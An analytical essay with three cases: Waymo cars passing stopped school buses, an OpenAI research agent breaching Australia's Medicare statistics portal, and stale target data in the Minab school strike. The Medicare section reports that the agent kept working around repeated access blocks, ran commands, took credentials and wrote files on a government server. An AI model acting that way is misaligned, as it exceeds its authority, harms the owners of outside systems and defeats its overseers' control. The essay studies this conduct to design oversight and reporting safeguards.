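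Most of the reports came from Austin, Texas. In a letter of 20 November, the school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Quartz reports that five of the passes happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. That assurance was premature, because Waymo's chronology shows that installation only began that day and took until 17 November. Some of the five passes may therefore have involved cars that still had the old software.

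The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses. Waymo refused, although its release criteria allow for a partial suspension of service when monitoring reveals a new risk. On 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had stopped service during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said that the fixes were sufficient and that it would keep operating.

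The violations continued, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A short suspension would have cost Waymo some fares and left some passengers without a ride for a few hours a day. The district's request seems reasonable, given that Waymo had not yet shown that the hotfix worked in the field.

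### A remote assistant's wrong answer

One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

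The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, the vehicle behind followed, and nobody crashed.

Favarò and colleagues explained in 2023 that Waymo's remote assistants provide information and direction while the car continues to do all the driving. But if the car acts on whatever the assistant tells it, the assistant has in effect made the decision. The hotfix changed how the car treats a bus once the car has registered that the signals are active, so it could not have prevented this violation if the assistant's wrong answer was the cause.

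A human fallback has an error rate like any other component, and the effect of that rate depends on where the person sits in the design. The airline technician in the first section can only catch errors that the software has already made, so the two error rates multiply. Waymo's remote assistant can also turn a correct stop into a violation, so the assistant's errors add to the car's own:

P(illegal pass) = a + q × e

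Here a is the share of stopped buses that the car passes without requesting help, q is the share at which it requests help, and e is the share of requests that receive a wrong "No". The formula assumes that the car always follows the assistant's answer. Suppose the car wrongly passes 1 bus in 10,000 without requesting help, requests help at 1 in 20, and receives a wrong "No" to 1 request in 100. It will pass 6 buses in 10,000, and five of those six violations will result from the assistants' wrong answers. Further work on the car's own software could then prevent at most one violation in six.

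Waymo would have to measure e on the questions its cars actually send to assistants. These are likely to be harder than average, because a car sends a question when its software is uncertain, perhaps due to glare or a partly hidden bus. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 such questions with no errors to show at 95% confidence that assistants wrongly answer "No" less than once in 1,000 times.

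A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends a car past children rather than delaying traffic for a minute. Waymo could require a second person to confirm every "No", or keep the car stationary if its own cameras still show a stop arm. Either change would make cars wait longer, which would count against them under the impeded-progress criterion.

The NTSB has not determined why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor view or too little time, or may have assumed from the passing traffic that the signals were off. Two months earlier, CleanTechnica (2025) had quoted Waymo's announcement that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and safety case programmes against industry standards. Such an audit can confirm that a company has suitable procedures and training, but it cannot show how often assistants answer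 wrongly unless the auditor samples their answers.

### Incidents after the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will assess the hotfix and look for the causes of later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. In its 6 November filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

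This finding is compatible with the hotfix having helped. The defective release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query. Suppose NHTSA counted 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed. Most of the incidents would have come after the hotfix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. If it counted 90 afterwards, the rate would have risen to 2.6. A proper comparison would also account for changes in the fleet's mileage. Even if the rate fell, the hotfix did not end the violations, which may have several causes.

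Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, since about five months of school fell within that period. But a citation requires someone to notice the violation and issue a ticket. The first known event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company could make a stronger case by publishing the number of illegal passes its monitoring has detected since March.

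Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026. One recall concerned cars that failed to remain stopped for police officers' hand signals, and the other concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The hand-signal defect resembles the school-bus one, but the two may have unrelated causes.

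### Low crash rates and repeated violations

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is fairly strong. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by the Waymo researcher Kusano and colleagues. In 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than a human benchmark. The later comparison covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

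Insurance claims show a similar pattern, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026.

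A school-bus defect would hardly affect such averages. Suppose human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 80% fewer. The defective release drove about 16 million miles, over which human drivers would have had 48 injury crashes and Waymo about 10. Suppose also that Waymo's cars passed 100 stopped buses in those miles, and that 1 pass in 1,000 injured a child. The expected number of injuries would rise by 0.1. With 1,000 passes, it would rise by 1, and Waymo's rate would still be 78% below the human rate.

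The law requires drivers to wait at every stopped school bus because children may step out from behind it before a driver can react. Waymo noted in its recall report to NHTSA that the cars' pedestrian detection and avoidance systems worked normally as they passed the buses. This lowers the risk, but sensors cannot detect a child who is completely hidden. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo reported minor injuries. The accident shows how a child can appear too late for the car to avoid a collision, although it did not involve a school bus.

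The absence of injuries at school buses is weak evidence of safety because there were few known passes. If none of the 24 passes that Austin's school district counted led to a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is still about 12% per pass. The true figure is probably far lower, but 24 passes alone are too few to show that.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet that prevents dozens of injuries at intersections but endangers children at bus stops may do more good than harm overall, but it leaves those children worse off. Because all of the cars run the same software, a defect can endanger children wherever the fleet operates, whereas one careless human driver endangers only the children on his or her own route. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

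In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman uses the failure to question mileage as evidence of safety. He argues that Waymo should have found the defect sooner if it was old, and that if it was new, the earlier miles were driven on different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. Waymo's account that the behaviour appeared only with the August release supports the second possibility. The crash studies also cover miles driven before that release. The largest covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, and the company had passed 100 million by July 2025.

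Koopman's argument is strong for rare situations with special rules and weaker for ordinary driving. Waymo repeats its collision tests for each release, and a new version probably keeps most of its predecessor's ability to avoid other cars. But 56.7 million miles may include too few encounters with stopped school buses to show how well the cars handle them, and even a perfect record would no longer apply after an update changed that behaviour.

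Koopman also roughly calculates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', while Waymo says its record is better. Human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Koopman also argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week will accumulate more violations than any one person, even if it is more careful.

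### What outsiders can check

Much of the public evidence exists because Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing traffic. Atlanta's public schools recorded only six violations, and Koopman notes that reports there depended on witnesses. Differences between cities may therefore reflect how well each one records violations. The video lets outsiders confirm that a car passed a bus with its stop arm out, but it cannot show why the car moved.

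Waymo's explanation is the only public account of what caused the original defect. The company was legally required to file it, and the release dates, vehicle numbers and citations make parts of it checkable. Nobody outside the company can use the filing to test whether the change in prediction caused the behaviour, because that would require running the old and new software on the same encounters.

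A letter from the regulator, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), lists the records that would settle most of the open questions. It asked Waymo for:

- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus
- the software version and video for each incident
- the time at which the car requested remote help, and video of any help it received
- the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do
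- the results of all related tests and simulations

The number of encounters would allow a comparison between Waymo's violation rate and that of human drivers. The software versions and remote-assistance records would make it possible to tell failures of the original software from those of the hotfix and the assistants. The test results could show whether Waymo had checked for the conflict before the August release. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer, so NHTSA may know far more than it has made public. In its November 2026 filing, even the number of incidents is withheld.

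The NTSB may publish some of the missing information. Koopman expected its investigation to take 12 to 24 months and to end with recommendations, which are not binding on Waymo or NHTSA.

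## An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, to complete a task. OpenAI had no established rule for deciding whom to tell about the breach, or when, whereas Waymo was legally required to report its school-bus defect. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September.

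### What the agent did

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Gibson quotes much of the apology in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The company uses tasks like this to train its models to find and analyse published information. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

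Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent met repeated blocks while searching for the figure and looked for ways around them (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files.

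OpenAI and Services Australia both report that the agent wrote files to the server, so this is well established. Neither found any sign that it reached an individual's medical records. It probably didn't, but that conclusion depends on how complete the logs are, and a forensic investigation was still under way when Albanese spoke. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" and denied that the system had been compromised in any way. His denial is hard to reconcile with an outsider running commands on the server. Albanese claimed only that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network, which is easier to support.

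OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials. On 10 September, its security team told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of this. Eighteen days later, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but its first statement could have given Services Australia less reason to replace the credentials.

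### Specifying an agent's authority

Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent instructions as detailed as those a new human operator would get, but no more access than an untrusted service account (a login that belongs to a program). The table applies their advice to the skin-medicine task. The rules in it are invented. The gateway is ordinary software that all the agent's requests must pass through.

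| Part of the specification | Rule for the agent | Enforcement outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools and targets | Use the search tool and pages that organisations have published | The gateway accepts requests only from approved tools |
| Forbidden actions | Do not write to outside servers or use a login that OpenAI did not issue | The gateway blocks uploads and unknown credentials |
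| Conditions for stopping | Stop after three refusals in one task | The gateway counts refusals and then closes the connection |
| Actions needing approval | Ask before requesting data that require an account | The gateway holds the request until a named person approves it |

OpenAI's models were supposed to use published statistics, but no gateway can enforce a rule that broad. The company's review also found that a model had used a public New South Wales crime-mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers, and had received configuration details and job logs. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. A gateway that blocked every unfamiliar credential would have stopped the agents in Victoria, but it would also have blocked ordinary use of the crime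 map.

Checking addresses alone would not have protected Medicare either. The portal is public, and any sensible list of allowed sites on medicine spending would include it. The gateway would also have to check what each request does, and a harmful request can look ordinary.

Counting refusals is cruder but needs no such judgement. The count should cover the whole task, because an agent with a separate allowance for each site could restart its count each time it changed sites, as this agent did when it moved from the institute to Services Australia. Stopping must also be an acceptable result, because if training gives credit only for producing a figure, an agent that stops properly scores no better than one that never tried.

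Developers could avoid the danger to outside servers by training agents on a stored copy of the web. The copy would go out of date and leave out many interactive tools, so agents trained on it might be worse at live research. A stored copy still seems the better default for an experimental model with reduced safeguards.

### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, and a severe incident can involve all of them. The Medicare breach does:

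1. A technical component fails when, for example, a model makes a bad prediction or a piece of software breaks. Here the portal had a security flaw, and the model planned its next steps badly.
2. The operational loop fails when the agent's cycle of observing, planning and acting lacks a working check or stopping rule. The agent carried on after repeated blocks.
3. Agentic conduct fails when the agent's actions go beyond what it is authorised to do, or breach requirements such as honesty or privacy. The agent read non-public files and wrote new ones.
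4. Network and governance arrangements fail when the organisation or group of agents around the action does not contain it. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach and another month to report it.

The levels are useful mainly for identifying who can fix what. Services Australia can repair the flaw in its portal, but that protects only one website, and the agent had already tried another. OpenAI can add a stopping rule that works on every site. The second level also keeps engineers from blaming everything on the model, because if nobody gave the agent a stopping rule, its designers are responsible for that.

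### The contents of an action record

An investigator needs a separate entry for each action an agent takes. This one is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 June 2026, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Agent and model version | Research agent 4.2, model build 519 |
| Delegated by | Coordinator agent 17, for task owner J. Ortiz |
| Permission in force | Policy 12: read published pages, write nothing, stop after three refusals |
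| Tool call | Web tool, request to an outside statistics server |
| Inputs | Full address, and a fingerprint of the 128-byte file sent |
| Effect | Gateway allowed the request; server confirmed that it saved the file |

The entry shows that the agent exceeded its authority by writing, which Policy 12 forbids, and that the gateway failed by letting the request through. Ortiz is the person to ask about the task. The server's owner can find the file by its fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, and delete it.

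Investigators would need earlier entries to see what the agent had read, and entries from other runs to see whether other agents did the same thing. The effect field contains only the server's response, so investigators should compare it with the server's own logs. They cannot tell from the entry why the agent wrote the file.

Albanese dates the Medicare breach to 18 June and Information Age dates it to 19 June, probably because it happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Recording log times in UTC avoids this confusion.

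*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also recommends recording changes to an agent's memory, keeping versions of each policy and making the log tamper-evident. The versions are essential because if someone edits Policy 12 in July without changing its number, the June entry no longer shows what the agent was allowed to do.

OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If there were one billion runs with 50 tool calls each, a log with one kilobyte per call would take up 50 terabytes, which is affordable. Saving every page the agents saw, at 100 kilobytes each, would take 5 petabytes.

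Finding the bad runs is harder than storing them. If 10 of the billion runs involved a break-in, and an automatic filter wrongly flagged 1 harmless run in 10,000, reviewers would get about 100,000 false alarms along with the 10 real cases. Searching for every confirmed write to an outside server would probably return a much shorter list. OpenAI says the review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to an earlier headline linked in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

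A complete log creates a privacy problem because it copies whatever the agent handles. For the Medicare breach, that would include another organisation's credentials and internal files, and in everyday use it would include people's questions and documents. Engineers can keep only fingerprints of the contents in the main log and put the contents themselves in a restricted store that deletes them after a set time. Services Australia could then work out which files the agent took by comparing fingerprints of its own files with those in the log. However, OpenAI found the breach up to 54 days after it happened, so a store that kept contents for 30 days might already have lost them.

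A language model can write a plausible but false account of what it did, so asking the agent is unreliable, even though it would be much easier. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish narratives that rationalise an outcome afterwards from explanations that give testable evidence. The gateway should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out.

An agent's written reasoning can still suggest where to look. OpenAI maintains that the Medicare agent was trying to find the original figure throughout. That fits the agent's movement from one source of health statistics to another, but its purpose is still an interpretation, unlike the files on the server, which can be observed directly.

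### Responsibility in teams of agents

Like the coordinator in the invented entry, one agent in a team typically divides a job among the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used software and consulting tasks to study why such teams can act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to do less because another member might act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

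Naming a safety lead and having the coordinator publish a safety specification reliably helped, but group chats and mutual critique did not. A plausible reason is that in a group chat, every agent learns about a problem but no particular agent is responsible for it, whereas a lead or a written specification settles who is responsible. A safety lead still can't replace a gateway, because a lead that runs on the same model as the rest of the team may make the same mistakes.

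OpenAI attributes the Medicare breach to one model, so a handoff between agents probably did not cause it. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which authorisation violations became more common in some hierarchies as tasks passed through more agents, even when the teams completed more of their work. A coordinator told to find a figure in published sources might tell the next agent to find the figure without passing on the restriction. Software can prevent this by attaching the original permission to the task and letting each agent narrow but not widen it. The chain of delegation should also end with a person such as Ortiz, because Pan and colleagues warn against treating an agent as the accountable control.

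### Incident notification

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and alerts the national cyber security centre | 88 |
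| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The company began reviewing old runs only after its models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability in July. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July. At that time, nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its servers five weeks earlier.

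The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have wanted to check the facts, but it needed few of them to send a first alert. In the meantime, Services Australia could not fix the flaw because it did not know about it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

OpenAI then sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. Albanese reasonably criticised the delay and the choice of a public mailbox, although his own government took nine days to pass the news to his office.

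Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had treated misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, mainly as a research topic to describe in publications. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, the company acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting it. A systems engineer would write notification as a requirement, with a deadline and an owner:

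> If an agent is found to have read non-public data or changed anything on another organisation's system, the incident officer must reach that organisation's security team and the national cyber authority within three days of the discovery, and keep trying until both acknowledge the alert.

Under this hypothetical rule, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days before the email. The acknowledgement matters because an email can sit unread. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, and because it starts only on discovery, it also favours a company that does not look for such actions. The developer therefore also needs a limit on how long such an action can go undetected.

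### OpenAI's response

After the breach, OpenAI added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff could now step in immediately and stop training if a model used the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Stopping training should shorten an incident, but an agent can write a file before anyone reads the alert. Asked whether an OpenAI model could breach Australian water, gas or oil facilities, Kwon said the company did not know because it would depend on the facilities' security.

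OpenAI also began publishing incident reports, releasing six that covered the previous six months with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. The published reports are useful for learning how agents fail, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs OpenAI searched and the share of incidents its search would catch. Short public descriptions are a common problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 24 cases from public sources, notes that many of them contained too little information to grade easily.

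The list of affected Australian sites has also grown. OpenAI named four bodies in September and had notified the government of a sixth site by 10 October, according to Bot Mutiny. At the October hearing, Anthropic reported that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, though a review that wasn't thorough could have missed some.

### Australia's policy response

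Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to review how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI. He also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

A reporting law would have to define which incidents count. The Medicare breach clearly would, but the failed attempts to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare and the job logs returned by the public crime map are less clear. If developers had to report every doubtful request from billions of runs, the serious reports could be lost among the rest. Services Australia already took a day and a half to notice a single email. A law could require an immediate alert when an agent gains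 unauthorised access or changes something, and a periodic summary of failed attempts and doubtful cases.

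## Target data and human checks in the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military's target database listed the building as a military site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Press accounts agree that the information about the school was years out of date, but they differ on how much AI contributed.

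### What is known about the strike

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, and puts the death toll at 156. In a July letter, 25 senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), and Iranian state media have reported 182.

The evidence of US responsibility is strong even without the findings. Just Security notes that a video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school on the same day, and that only the United States is known to have Tomahawks in this war. Within a week, the military's first damage reviews pointed to a US strike, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. President Trump suggested that pictures of the missile fragments could be "AI generated"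 but offered no evidence.

The chronology below combines Cohen's report and the senators' letter with The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school |
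| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school |
| Later years | Analysts review the site several more times, but nobody updates the target database |
| 28 February 2026 | The missile hits the school |
| April 2026 | Investigators submit their report to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region |

The analyst wrote the 2019 note in a tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

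### Disputed causes

Outdated information is the best-supported cause of the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Central Command had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and later reports added the unread note and the repeated reviews. Accounts still conflict on how the database listed the site. Most describe a naval facility, but the Washington Post's sources said it was listed as a factory, according to Newser.

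Anonymous sources told CNN that senior officers received messages warning that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' account of the report. The sources said the officers bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. If so, the software flagged the problem, but the procedure allowed officers to proceed despite the warnings.

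Over-reliance on AI is the least clear of the three causes. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who listed over-reliance alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the analysts who compile target lists in advance.

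Both accounts could be true. Analysts could have left the wrong entry in the database years before the war, and officers could then have trusted software to do checks that used to take people hours. Fewer people were also available to catch the mistake, because the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Those teams had helped check targets and compile lists of protected sites such as schools.

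Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven may have worked as specified, but a program that correctly passes on an outdated entry can still contribute to an accident, much as the Mars Polar Lander crashed without any component failing.

Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. The New York Times says Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

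Maven's logs might show whether an AI recommended the building or it came straight from an older list, which dates and warnings the approving officer saw, and how long the officer spent on the decision.

The military also put off one of its usual ways of learning from a notable strike, a third stage of damage assessment in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Even if that is right, Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while it was still launching strikes, so other commanders could not use them to avoid a similar mistake.

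### A target record that expires

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so do not get them. One such feature would be a requirement that the evidence for every target be current. To enforce it, the database would have to store the age of the evidence separately from the age of the entry. This invented record concerns a different building:

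| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classification | Naval storage building |
| Last edited | 12 January 2026, to convert the coordinates to a new format |
| Images | Satellite image, 3 May 2013 |
| Last confirmation of use | 3 May 2013, from that image |
| Conflicting reports | Analyst's note, 2019: possible school. Unresolved |
| Approved by | Cdr. L. Marsh, 12 January 2026 |
| Expires | 3 May 2014 |
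| Status | **Blocked** |

An officer who saw only the classification, the last edit and the approval would think the record was less than seven weeks old on the day the war began, when the evidence behind it was almost 13 years old. Commander Marsh may have approved only the new coordinates, but the approval looks like confirmation that the building is still a naval store.

Combining sources can hide old evidence in the same way. Suppose a program adds last week's radar data to the 2013 image and stamps the result with last week's date. The radar may show that the building is still standing, but only the 2013 image is evidence of what the building is used for. The program should therefore date each conclusion by the evidence that supports it.

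The right expiry period depends on how often buildings change use. Suppose 1 in 200 changes each year. Among 1,000 targets with ten-year-old evidence, about 49 would be wrong (1,000 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰)). If the evidence were at most a year old, no more than about five would be wrong. A planner could set a shorter period for buildings near homes, where an error is likely to kill more people.

The software should block the use of expired records rather than only show a warning, because a warning leaves the decision to people in a hurry. Commanders would still need an exception for urgent threats, such as a missile launcher that is about to fire. The software could require a name and a reason for each exception, and refuse exceptions for whole batches of targets or for buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

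The main objection is that such a rule might have blocked much of the target list. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, so many naval records may have been old. Analysts might also renew records without checking them, to clear the backlog. Requiring a new image for each renewal would make this harder, though someone would still have to study the image.

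The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target data with public services such as Google Maps, and people to review any mismatch. Public maps are incomplete, so a match could not prove that a building was military, but a school on the map would be a good reason to stop.

### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That does not mean each target got 86 seconds of attention, because many teams can work at once. The number of teams needed is:

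teams = targets × time per check / time available

The table compares 1,000 checks done on the first day, by teams working around the clock in shifts, with the same checks spread over the previous three weeks at eight hours a day.

| Time per check | Teams on duty at once, first day only | Teams, previous three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 12 |
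| 8 hours | 334 | 48 |

If each team has three analysts who work eight-hour shifts, and each check takes two hours, doing all the checks on the first day would require 756 people. Spreading the same checks over three weeks would require 36. According to the senators' letter, the administration spent weeks planning the war. The school building had stood in the same place for years, so the pace of the first day does not explain why nobody checked it earlier.

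These figures assume that the images are already available, the work arrives evenly, each team checks its own targets and the approving officers keep up. If one commander had to approve every strike, he or she would have 86 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on it. Ten officers on duty at a time would have about 14 minutes per strike. A check done three weeks early can go out of date, so planners would want a short second look just before the strike, which would take seven more teams at ten minutes per target.

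Extra teams help little if they all consult the same database. Twenty analysts who compare a target with its MIDB entry will all find that it matches, as the airline's assistant did with its outdated index. A real check requires a source independent of the original entry, such as a new image or a public map.

Even good checks miss some errors, and a faster pace of strikes lets more of them through. If 1 record in 100 is wrong and the checks catch nine errors out of ten, the military would hit about one wrong building per 1,000 targets. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, so the same rates would mean about 13 wrong buildings. Lewis warns that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

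### The case for speed and the case for verification

Speed can save lives on the attacking side. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites a general who credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That could decide whether a crew approaching an air-defence missile survives. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had compressed some processes from hours or days into seconds. A mobile launcher may move before a slower process finds it, and hitting many sites at once gives the defenders less time to react.

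Brennan also argues that analysts must know when to question the machine, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubts they have time. He told O'Connor that the window for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small", and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued.

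Humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out not to be. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions at Minab, and that the strike therefore violated the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school.

What is feasible depends on the target. A crew under fire may have only seconds to respond to a launcher, but planners had weeks to examine a fixed building with a visible fence and play area. The argument for speed is strong for threat warnings and moving targets, but weak for this school. Planners may have had good reasons to hit the naval base on the first day, but they could still have checked the building next door beforehand. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the military's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles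 Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### US policy on human judgment and testing

US policy leaves the decision to strike with a commander, who must distinguish military from civilian objects. But according to The Decoder, current targeting doctrine does not require "target vetting", which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Requiring vetting for fixed targets would be a modest change.

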